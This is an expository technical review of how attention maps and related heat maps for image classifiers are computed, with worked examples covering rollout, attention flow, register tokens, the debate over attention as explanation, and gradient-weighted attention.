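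Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They fit the weights to the unit's responses to all kinds of photographs, then use the description to predict its responses to new ones. When they replaced the real responses in the network with the predicted ones, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier descriptions, which relied mainly on the strongest responses.

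*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) examines both ends of the response range for neurons in the monkey visual system. The researchers used a model of each neuron to screen 1.2 million photographs for those predicted to excite it most and suppress it most. Many of these neurons respond in a graded way, and for them the most excitatory photographs alone would cover only half of the range. Adding the most suppressive ones helps, but the theorem's decoder is given both extremes and still fails.

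The method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead starts from an image that excites a unit. It searches for images that look very different but keep the response, and for images that look similar but silence the unit. The researchers did this with ten photographs for each of 12 class outputs of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. Such a search could distinguish the two units in the opening example, because removing the orange colour from the goldfish silences the unit that computes ab but only halves the response of the other.

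### Networks with more linear units

The theorem also suggests changing the network. If simpler units are more predictable from their peaks, people should find them easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this pattern in 84 units of Inception-V1 for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could predict responses from synthesized images. For each unit, they started activation maximization from 20 photographs that excite it strongly and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. In a linear unit, it wouldn't change.

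People did better on units whose gradients turned less during the first steps. The correlation between the angle and their scores was modest (−0.36), and it weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps. A second measure, the distance between the path of the search and a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary and suggest training networks to have more linear units, then testing whether people understand them better.

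## How attention weights become a heat map, and what that costs

Activation maximization often takes hundreds of steps to find its image, whereas a vision transformer has already computed the weights for an attention map by the time it returns a class. But one photograph produces about 5.6 million weights, which must be reduced to 196 patch scores to make a heat map. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different patches the highest score.

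### Attention gates in convolutional networks

An ordinary convolutional network has no attention weights, but designers can add modules that compute something similar. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, proposed a module with two gates. The first multiplies each channel by a number between 0 and 1. The second, called the spatial gate, does the same for each position in the grid, so its numbers already form a small heat map. It works as follows:

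1. At each position, compute the average and the maximum of the responses across all channels. This gives two grids.
2. Slide a 7 × 7 filter over the two grids together to get one number per position.
3. Pass each number through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply every channel's response at that position by the result.

The filter has only 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 weights, so the gate adds little computation. In a ResNet-50 that already had the channel gate, adding the spatial gate raised the arithmetic per image from 3.860 to 3.864 billion operations and lowered the ImageNet error rate from 22.80% to 22.66%. The error rate without either gate was 24.56%, so most of the improvement came from the channel gate, which does not produce a map.

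The gate's values aren't shares, because they don't have to add up to 1 and could be 0.9 everywhere. A high value also doesn't mean that a lot of information passes through. A gate value of 0.9 lets through 0.09 of a channel response of 0.1, while a gate value of 0.4 lets through 2 of a response of 5. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each with its own gate, and a gate's grid doesn't show what later layers do with the responses.

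Woo and colleagues used Grad-CAM to show which regions their trained networks relied on. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) also used it for a ResNet-18 with these attention modules, which they had trained to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. This choice seems sensible because Grad-CAM at least takes the class score into account.

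### The last layer of a vision transformer

The simplest map from a vision transformer uses only the last layer. Since the network predicts the class from the class token alone, only that token's row of the last attention table affects the prediction. Averaging this row over the 12 heads and dropping the class token's weight on itself leaves 196 weights, which form the 14 × 14 grid.

Averaging hides differences between heads. If one head attends mostly to the goldfish and another to the water, the average marks both, and a viewer can't tell whether each head attended to the whole image. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) therefore displayed the heads separately, in different colours. In their transformers, which they trained without labels using a method called DINO, different heads picked out different objects or parts of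 objects, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

These pictures did a lot to make attention maps popular, but they are a poor guide to ordinary classifiers. Caron and colleagues also turned the maps into masks by keeping the patches that held 60% of the attention. They compared the masks with the true outlines of objects in a standard set of photographs, dividing the area that mask and object share by the area that they cover together:

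| Patch size | Random baseline | Trained with labels | Trained with DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0% | 27.3% | 45.9% |
| 8 pixels | 21.8% | 23.7% | 44.7% |

The transformer trained with labels barely beat the random baseline. Its maps may still be faithful, because a classifier may well use the background, but a classifier's last layer can't be expected to give crisp outlines of objects. Even for DINO, *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes the class token's map as noisy, although it often highlights the main objects.

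### Attention rollout

A deeper problem with a last-layer map is that a high weight on a token doesn't show that the information came from that token's patch. Before the last layer, the token at the goldfish's position has passed through eleven layers and collected information from other patches in each. The class token could give that token a high weight and still receive information largely about the water.

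Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input, which they called attention rollout and attention flow. Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. The proportion that travels along a path through the layers is then the product of the weights on that path, and a patch's score is the sum over all paths that lead to it. Matrix multiplication computes exactly this sum:

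1. In each layer, average the attention tables of all heads to get one table W.
2. Average W with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The result, A = 0.5W + 0.5I, allows for the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content.
3. Multiply the tables of all layers together, with the last layer on the left.
4. Take the class token's row of the product, drop its own entry and arrange the rest as a grid.

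Suppose a transformer has two layers and three tokens: the class token and two patches, a and b. In layer 2, only the class token's row of the attention matrix matters.

| Row | Attention weights for class token, a, b | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, patch a | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.4 |
| Layer 1, patch b | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 |
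| Layer 2, class token | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 |

The last-layer map prefers a to b by 7 to 1. Rollout adds up the three routes by which each patch can reach the class token:

a: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.3775

b: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.245

The class token's own entry is also 0.3775, so the complete row is (0.3775, 0.3775, 0.245). The ratio of a to b has shrunk to about 1.5 to 1, mainly because a's token attended mostly to b in layer 1, so much of what it later passes to the class token comes from b. A heat map leaves out the class token, so a would get 61% of the total and b 39%.

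Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied rollout to their vision transformer. They reported that the network attends to regions relevant to the class, but illustrated this only with examples. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies rollout to the image-processing part of Gemma 3, a language model that accepts pictures, and gets a separate map for each of the 256 visual tokens that enter the language model. However, it multiplies the attention weights from only the last few layers, so the maps trace back to tokens that earlier layers have already mixed, not all the way to the pixels.

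### What the equal split assumes

Abnar and Zuidema derive the 0.5 from a simplified layer. They write the layer's output as V + WV, or (W + I)V, where V is the tokens that enter the layer and W is the matrix of attention weights. Each row of W + I adds up to 2, and halving it brings the sum back to 1. This would be right if attention only added a weighted average of the incoming tokens to each token.

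The vector that attention adds to a token has gone through further matrices and can be much shorter or longer than the token's own vector. If the token has length 10 and the addition has length 1, rollout's equal split between them greatly exaggerates the effect of attention. Rollout also uses the same split for every token in every layer. In a 12-layer network, this assumes that information passes through attention six times and skips it six times, on average.

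The choice matters even in the small example. Here is what happens to a and b if attention gets a different share of the split:

| Share given to attention | Score of a | Score of b | Preferred patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.216 | 0.075 | a, by 2.9 to 1 |
| 50% (rollout) | 0.378 | 0.245 | a, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.342 | 0.483 | b, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 100% (no skip connection) | 0.210 | 0.680 | b, by 3.2 to 1 |

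The attention weights are identical in all four rows, yet either patch can score higher on the map. A rollout map doesn't show how much of it depends on the 50%.

Abnar and Zuidema themselves urge caution about rollout because it makes many simplifying assumptions. As Jia and colleagues point out, rollout uses the same attention weights that route information through the network, but it combines them by averaging across heads and multiplying across layers, which the network does not do.

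*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) describes a variant that multiplies the tables separately for each head instead of averaging the heads. The first head of every layer forms one chain, the second head another, and so on. The method keeps only the values well above each chain's mean and then combines the 12 results, so that a head with a flat map doesn't dilute the others. But the first head in one layer has no special connection to the first head in the next, because each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before passing them on. Abnar and Zuidema had already pointed out that an analysis of single heads must account for this mixing.

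### Attention flow

Attention flow starts from the same averaged tables but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A patch's score is the most that can flow between it and the class token without exceeding any capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow uses the smallest weight along a path, whereas rollout multiplies the weights.

In the example, patch a can send 0.3 through the class token in layer 1, 0.35 through its own token and 0.05 through b's, for a total of 0.70. Patch b can send 0.1, 0.35 and 0.05 through the same three tokens, respectively the class token, its own and a's, for a total of 0.50. The preference for a is 1.4 to 1, close to rollout's result. The scores don't add up to 1 because each patch's flow is calculated separately, with the whole network of pipes available to it. With more than two layers, different paths can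 share a pipe, and finding the best way to divide its capacity requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by blanking it out and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. For 2,000 sentences, they correlated the ranking of words by importance with the ranking by attention:

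| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 (last) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention does well in the first layer, where each token still stands for its own word, but badly in the layers above. Tracing the weights back clearly helped in this network, but it helped much less in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model tested on judging whether a text is positive or negative. That test compared attention with gradients instead of with the effect of blanking out words, and the correlations in the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Both experiments used text rather than images, and the better result in the first may be partly due to the small network and to a task in which one word usually determines the answer.

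Flow also takes far more computation than rollout. With d layers and n tokens, the number of steps grows in proportion to dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow. Shrinking the patches from 16 to 8 pixels raises the number of tokens from 197 to 785, which multiplies the steps by about 16 for rollout and about 250 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) leaves flow out of its experiments because it is much slower than rollout. Flow did no better than rollout at the last layer in the blanking test, so most people who make heat maps lose little by skipping it.

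### How long a heat map takes

A last-layer map or a rollout map requires only the forward pass that the classifier already makes. Grad-CAM also needs a backward pass. Integrated gradients sums gradients at many points on a straight path from a blank image to the photograph. The slowest methods alter the photograph and run the classifier again each time. Occlusion slides a grey square across the image, RISE hides random parts of it, and LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies.

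Two studies timed these methods on images of 224 × 224 pixels. Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 photographs and averaged the times for most methods over eight networks, but they could time rollout on only one of them, the base vision transformer. Ayyar and colleagues timed every method on the same type of transformer. Both studies include AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers.

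| Method | Nishankar and colleagues | Ayyar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 27 ms | 32 ms |
| Attention rollout | 41 ms (one network) | 11 ms |
| AttnLRP | 57 ms (one network) | 90 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 480 ms | – |
| RISE | 670 ms | – |
| LIME | 1.5 s | – |
| Occlusion | 11 s | – |

Attention maps take far less time to compute than maps from methods that alter the image. For 1,000 photographs, rollout would take 41 seconds at the slower of its two speeds, RISE about 11 minutes and occlusion about three hours.

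The two studies give conflicting results on whether attention rollout is also faster than Grad-CAM. In the 2025 study, Grad-CAM took about three times as long as rollout, which is expected because it adds a backward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. In the 2026 study, Grad-CAM's average includes several much smaller networks, which probably makes it look faster. Small differences in that study are also hard to interpret, because SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds and a single plain gradient took 32, even though SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a photograph. Both rollout and Grad-CAM are fast enough that the choice between them should depend on which map is more faithful.

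### Memory, and code that never stores the weights

Storing the attention weights also takes memory. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per weight, the base vision transformer's 5.6 million attention weights take up about 22 megabytes per photograph. This grows with the square of the number of tokens, so with 8-pixel patches it is about 355 megabytes. Caron and colleagues used 480-pixel images and 8-pixel patches for their pictures of separate heads, which gives 3,601 tokens. Storing all the tables of their small six-head transformer at that size would take about 3.7 gigabytes per image, although a last-layer map uses only one row from each of six tables.

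Much current software doesn't store these tables. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) observed in *FlashAttention* that standard attention code spends much of its time writing the tables to the graphics processor's main memory and reading them back. Their code splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit into a much smaller and faster memory on the chip, then processes one block at a time and keeps only a running result.

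The softmax seems to rule this out, because each weight depends on the total over the whole row. The solution is to correct the running result whenever the total changes. Take a row with scaled matches of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that the first block contains only the first two:

1. The exponentials of 2 and 1 are 7.39 and 2.72, with a total of 10.11. The running result is 0.73 times the first value plus 0.27 times the second.
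2. The exponential of 0 is 1, so the next block raises the total to 11.11.
3. The code multiplies the running result by 10.11/11.11, or 0.91, and adds 0.09 times the third value.

The result is the sum of the three values weighted by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as in ordinary attention. But the code never stores the finished row of weights, and it discards the provisional ones. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, a language model, Dao and colleagues cut the traffic to main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time for attention from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though the amount of arithmetic rose slightly. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of efficient attention, notes that memory use now grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, although the arithmetic still grows with the square of that number.

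Attention maps are a little less convenient to produce than they were in 2020. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documents a widely used library in which an optimized implementation is the default and an attention function may return its weights but doesn't have to. Someone who wants a map may need to switch to the basic implementation, which stores the full tables of attention weights and runs more slowly.

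A program can make a last-layer map with less work by saving the last layer's queries and keys and recomputing only the class token's row, which takes 197 dot products per head, or 2,364 in total. Rollout needs the complete tables of the earlier layers, but the program doesn't have to store them all at once. It can compute each layer's table as the photograph passes through, multiply it into a running product and discard it, so between layers it keeps a single 197 × 197 table of about 155 kilobytes.

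## What attention weights leave out

The maps in the previous section use only attention weights, but a transformer doesn't add attention weights to a class score. It uses them to mix value vectors. One head's output for the class token is

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ is that token's value vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that a class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in o, with weights u. Patch i then contributes aᵢ(u · vᵢ) to the score, so u · vᵢ is its effect per unit of attention. Here are three patches from a photograph that a classifier labels "goldfish". The third shows barbels, the whiskers that carp have and goldfish lack.

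| Patch | Attention weight | Effect on the goldfish score per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain water | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Orange scales | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Barbels | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 |

An attention map would be brightest on the water, which matters least. The scales matter most, and the barbels count against the label. A patch can also get a large weight but contribute little because its value vector is short, as Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, point out.

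### Sign and class

Softmax produces only positive weights. A map can therefore show that the barbels received some attention, but not that they lowered the goldfish score.

The weights also don't depend on which class someone wants to explain. The network computes every attention table before it computes any logit, so "goldfish" and "carp" get the same map. If the three patches affect the carp score by 0.1, −1.5 and 3.0 per unit of weight, they contribute 0.07, −0.30 and 0.30 to it. The scales now lower the score and the barbels raise it, the reverse of their effects on the goldfish score, but the map is unchanged. Rollout has the same limitation because, as Ayyar and colleagues note, it uses no information from the output layer.

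### Skip connections and feed-forward layers

A last-layer map leaves out what the class token already contained before that layer, which the skip connection carries to the output. Lappe and Giese measured this contribution in DINOv2, the successor to DINO, which comes in four sizes from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights. In the three smaller models, the last layer changed the class token greatly. In the largest, "giant", the vector from the skip connection was much longer than the vector from the patches. The class token was already close to its final form one layer earlier, so a last-layer map of the giant model mostly shows where small corrections came from.

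Attention maps ignore the feed-forward layers too. In the base vision transformer, these hold about 4.7 million of the 7.1 million weights in each layer. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) says researchers came to doubt raw last-layer maps because attention plays a small role within a layer. A feed-forward layer can also make the effect of one patch depend on another. Suppose two patches each add 0.5 to a token and a neuron computes ReLU(total − 0.9). The neuron outputs 0.1 with both patches and 0 with either one alone, so there is no correct way to split the credit by attention weight.

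### Mixed tokens and averaged heads

By the last layer, each token already mixes information from many patches, and some evidence from text models suggests that this makes attention less informative. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) correlated attention weights with gradients in two kinds of language network. One was a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector can depend on all the other words. The other processed each word separately before attention combined them. The rank correlation was about 0.39 for the BiLSTM and 0.69 for the simpler network on sentences from film reviews, and about 0.1 and 0.65 on newsgroup posts about sport. Jain and Wallace suspect that the mixing lowers the correlation. A vision transformer mixes its tokens in every layer, so its attention weights should be affected at least as much.

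Averaging attention weights over heads hides both where each head attended and how each head affected the class score, which also depends on that head's value vectors. Suppose one head gives the scales a weight of 0.9 and the water 0.1, and another does the reverse, so the average is 0.5 for each patch. If only the first head affects the goldfish score, by 1 per unit of weight for both patches, the scales contribute 0.9 and the water 0.1. If only the second head affects the score, the averaged map is the same, but the scales contribute 0.1 and the water 0.9.

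### Background patches that draw attention

The brightest spots on an attention map are sometimes in empty sky or on a blank wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to a small number of tokens with very high norms. In the giant version of DINOv2, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens stood out from about layer 15 of 40 onward and appeared mainly at patches that closely resemble their neighbours.

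To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received a single token as input:

| What the classifier had to predict | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| The type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| The ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

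The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses redundant patches as storage. A bright spot on the sky in an attention map therefore doesn't mean that the sky looked like evidence for the class, because the stored information could have come from anywhere in the photograph.

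Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, using a method they found for moving the high-norm tokens. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has another object's name written on it, and in their tests this attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches with writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing. So once a patch's token becomes high-norm, the model largely stops using the patch's own content.

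Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the larger versions of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on more networks and also found these tokens in small models. One was a small DeiT-III, which is trained on class labels, so the problem can therefore affect ordinary classifiers. The pattern was different in transformers that shrink their grid from stage to stage or restrict attention to windows. In one of these, the high-norm tokens predicted the class less well than ordinary tokens did.

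Baxevanakis and colleagues also saw bright spots in the attention maps of the large DINOv2 (the second-biggest size) where the output tokens had ordinary norms, and they conclude that a high-attention token isn't always a high-norm token. The mismatch may simply reflect where they measured the norms. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, report that norms in this model fall sharply in the final layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured them after that layer, but the last attention table is computed from the tokens that enter it. Before the final layer, Ma and colleagues found an average norm of 523 for the background patches that drew the most attention, compared with about 55 for other patches.

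### What creates the high-norm tokens

Jiang and colleagues tracked the high-norm tokens through OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The high norms appeared right after the feed-forward step of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons responded strongly at exactly those positions. A few feed-forward neurons can thus produce the most visible feature of an attention map, even though the map doesn't show that part of the network.

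Ma and colleagues looked for an earlier cause. In the large DINOv2, the affected patches first gave unusually large attention weights to the class token, peaking at 0.40 in layer 15. Their norms rose a few layers later, and the class token started to attend to them heavily only after that. To test whether the first step causes the others, they capped the weight that any patch could give the class token and shared out the excess among the other tokens. With a cap of zero, the average norm fell by 76%, from 523 to 124, and the class token's attention to these patches fell by 60%.

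This is good evidence that reading from the class token contributes to the problem, although the experiment used only 100 photographs. Reading from the class token can't be the whole cause, since a norm of 124 is still more than twice that of an ordinary patch. The two findings are compatible, because the class token could supply the information while the feed-forward neurons amplify it.

### Register tokens, with and without retraining

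To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues gave the network somewhere else to store information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which start from learned values, belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, and they used four in most experiments. DeiT-III's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.7%. A program that locates objects using the network's features found them in 27.1% of a standard set of photographs, up from 11.7%. For OpenCLIP, the same score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

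Training a large network again just to get cleaner maps is expensive. Jiang and colleagues avoid it by editing the responses of the neurons responsible:

1. Run a set of images through the network and find the tokens whose norm exceeds a threshold.
2. In the layers before these tokens appear, find the neurons with the highest average response at their positions. For OpenCLIP, the researchers kept ten.
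3. Add an extra token filled with zeros to the input.
4. As each new image passes through, copy each of these neurons' highest response to the extra token and set its responses everywhere else to zero.

The high norms then appear in the extra token instead of in the image. OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Deleting the responses instead of moving them lowered it by about 20%, so the network's accuracy depends on the stored information.

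Jiang and colleagues also turned last-layer attention maps into masks and compared them with object outlines. The overlap rose from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. A DINOv2 trained with registers scored 33.9%, although it classified more pixels correctly. These scores are evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful.

### Clean maps that miss most of the information

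Registers may make an attention map easier to misread. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that they remain tokens in the sequence and can attract concentrated attention. But they don't correspond to any part of the image, so the heat map leaves them out. If the class token gives 0.8 of its attention to registers and 0.2 to patches, software will usually stretch the 0.2 to full brightness, and the map will look as if it showed all of the class token's attention.

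Lappe and Giese tested whether this happens in DINOv2 with registers. In the last layer, they restricted the class token's attention to only the patches or only the registers, then compared each output with the normal one. The patches alone gave nearly the same image representation in the small and base models, but not in the large and giant models. In the giant model, the registers alone came closer. In one example from that model, the attention map looked clean, but the cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the layer's full output was −0.009, meaning the two vectors were practically unrelated.

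Not every image showed such an extreme mismatch, and Lappe and Giese found no sign of the problem in the widely used base model. They didn't test classifiers trained on labels. For a very large transformer, though, it would be sensible to accompany any map of the patches with a report of how much attention went to the registers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing were arguing about attention maps before vision transformers became common. Jain and Wallace started the dispute with their paper "Attention Is Not Explanation". They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

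"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether a network's output depends on its attention weights by keeping a trained network fixed and changing only those weights. It first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text, and then searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

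The goldfish example shows how this can happen. Weights of 0.20 on the water, 0.51 on the scales and 0.29 on the barbels give contributions of 0.02, 1.02 and −0.87. The total is still 0.17, but the map is now brightest on the scales.

One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where changing the weights did change the network's output for patients with the disease, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the network might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found.

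In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights correlate weakly with gradients, but not their experiments with altered weights. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, whereas the parts of a network that compute attention are trained together with the rest. A fairer comparison would use a complete second network that makes the same predictions with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such networks and found that their attention differed from the original network's, but less drastically than Jain and Wallace's altered weights did.

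They then gave the various sets of weights to a much simpler network that sees each word on its own. If the alternative weights were equally good explanations, they should be equally useful to it. The scores here are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
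| Original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, although in a fourth data set, on anemia, the alternative weights did just as well. But the test only shows that the weights are useful to another network. It doesn't show that they are faithful, meaning that the original network reached a given prediction because of the words it attended to most.

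Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks were poor tests of attention as an explanation, because networks didn't need learned attention to do well on them. On news articles, a network with equal weights scored 0.960 and one with learned attention scored 0.964.

Later work made the experiments with a second network look less decisive for either side. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a large difference in attention is hard to interpret, because the second network's attention may also be a genuine explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the training method failed to produce different attention on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

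Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". According to Ayyar and colleagues, Bibal and colleagues took a similar position in 2022, arguing that attention may not be the explanation of a model's behaviour but can serve as one. Jain and Wallace grant that a prediction can have several explanations, but would then want the model to highlight all of them. Treating attention as one possible explanation is reasonable for someone who wants a first idea of where information came from, but it isn't enough for someone who needs to know whether a classifier would still answer "goldfish" if the water were removed from the image.

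### What carries over to images

All of these experiments used text, and most used networks with a single attention layer after a BiLSTM. The arithmetic is the same for images, since a vision transformer also adds up weighted value vectors. The number of weights that could be set differently is also about the same, with 196 patches in a photograph and an average of 179 tokens in a film review.

Different attention weights that leave the output nearly unchanged may be harder to find for an image classifier than for a text classifier. They would have to preserve 1,000 logits in an ImageNet classifier, compared with one probability in a review classifier. In a 12-layer transformer, changing the attention weights in an early layer also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, in every later layer. The results on text are a good reason to test attention maps of images,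 but the effects may differ in size.

Research on language models gives another reason for caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured how much attention a model paid to a word in an instruction not to use that word. The average was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it used the word anyway. The paper calls attention weights a routing signal, not a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

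### The faithfulness violation test

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often an explanation gets the direction of a token's effect wrong. The test removes the token with the largest absolute score and runs the model again. If the score was positive, the model's confidence in its original answer should fall, so a rise counts as a violation. The reverse applies to a negative score.

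Seven of their nine data sets were text, and two consisted of questions about photographs, with regions of the image as tokens. None was plain image classification. These are the averages for transformers, along with the correlation between the size of the scores and how much each token mattered in either direction:

| Explanation | Violations | Correlation with importance |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8% | 0.00 |
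| Raw attention, last layer | 45.4% | 0.36 |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% | 0.11 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 21.2% | 0.43 |

Raw attention contained some information about how much a token mattered, but it was barely better than chance at identifying whether the top token supported or opposed the answer. Rollout wasn't much better. In simpler networks with a single attention step, raw attention had fewer violations (30.9%, against 42.5% for random scores). On two text data sets, violations generally increased with the number of layers.

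The test can record a violation even when a token supported the answer. In the goldfish example, the water contributes +0.07. If softmax shares the removed water's weight between the other two patches in proportion, they get 0.67 and 0.33, and the score rises from 0.17 to 0.33, which counts as a violation. If the water's weight is set to zero and the others stay the same, the score falls to 0.10 and there is no violation. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing tokens, which reduces the dependence on any one of them. The test also treats a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one.

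In the goldfish example, the gradients are the effects per unit of weight, so multiplying each weight by its gradient gives the three contributions in the first table. On one of the photograph data sets, this step cut violations from 40% to 6%. Using only the gradient's sign cut them to 27%, and using only its size cut them to 25%, so the missing sign is only part of what is wrong with raw attention.

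## Adding gradients and relevance to attention, and testing the result

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient made explanations much better at showing whether part of an input supports or opposes a prediction, as measured by the faithfulness violation test. The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight is roughly how much the score would change per unit increase in that weight. It depends on the chosen class, the value vectors and the later layers, all of which a raw attention map leaves out. Researchers have mainly tried to improve attention maps in two ways, by weighting the attention tables by their gradients and by passing the class score backward through attention using fixed rules.

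### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, proposed a method that works as follows for an image classifier:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep every attention table A.
2. Choose a class and backpropagate its score to get the gradient ∇A for every weight in every table.
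3. Multiply each weight by its gradient and replace negative products with zero.
4. Average the products over the heads, which gives one table Ā per layer.
5. Start with R equal to the identity matrix. Going from the first layer to the last, replace R with R + ĀR.
6. Take the class token's row of R, drop its own entry and arrange the rest as a grid.

In the goldfish example from the previous section, the products were 0.07 for the water, 0.40 for the scales and −0.30 for the barbels. Step 3 turns them into 0.07, 0.40 and 0. The products for "carp" were 0.07, −0.30 and 0.30, which become 0.07, 0 and 0.30. The water no longer dominates, and the two classes now get different maps. Heads that don't affect the score also add nothing to the average, because their gradients are zero.

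The map does not show evidence against a class. The barbels, which count against "goldfish", get the same zero as a patch that has no effect on the score. Because negative values are clipped to zero before the heads are averaged, a patch that adds 0.4 to the score through one head and subtracts 0.4 through another still gets 0.2 on the map, although its net effect is zero.

Step 5 replaces rollout's multiplication. Suppose a network has two layers and two patches, a and b. In layer 2, the class token's row of Ā has 0.4 for a and 0.1 for b. In layer 1, the class token's row has 0.1 for a, patch a's row has 0.3 for b, and every other entry is zero. Patch a gets 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Patch b gets 0.1 directly and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 through a's token, for a total of 0.22.

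Rollout's arbitrary 50% is gone, but the size of the gradients now determines how much the indirect routes count. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would leave the classifier's ranking of the classes unchanged but make every entry of Ā ten times as large. Patch a would get 1 + 4 = 5 and patch b would get 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, so b would now have the higher value. Chefer and colleagues note that weighting by gradients typically makes the values small. When they are small enough, the indirect routes hardly matter and the map is close to a plain sum over the layers.

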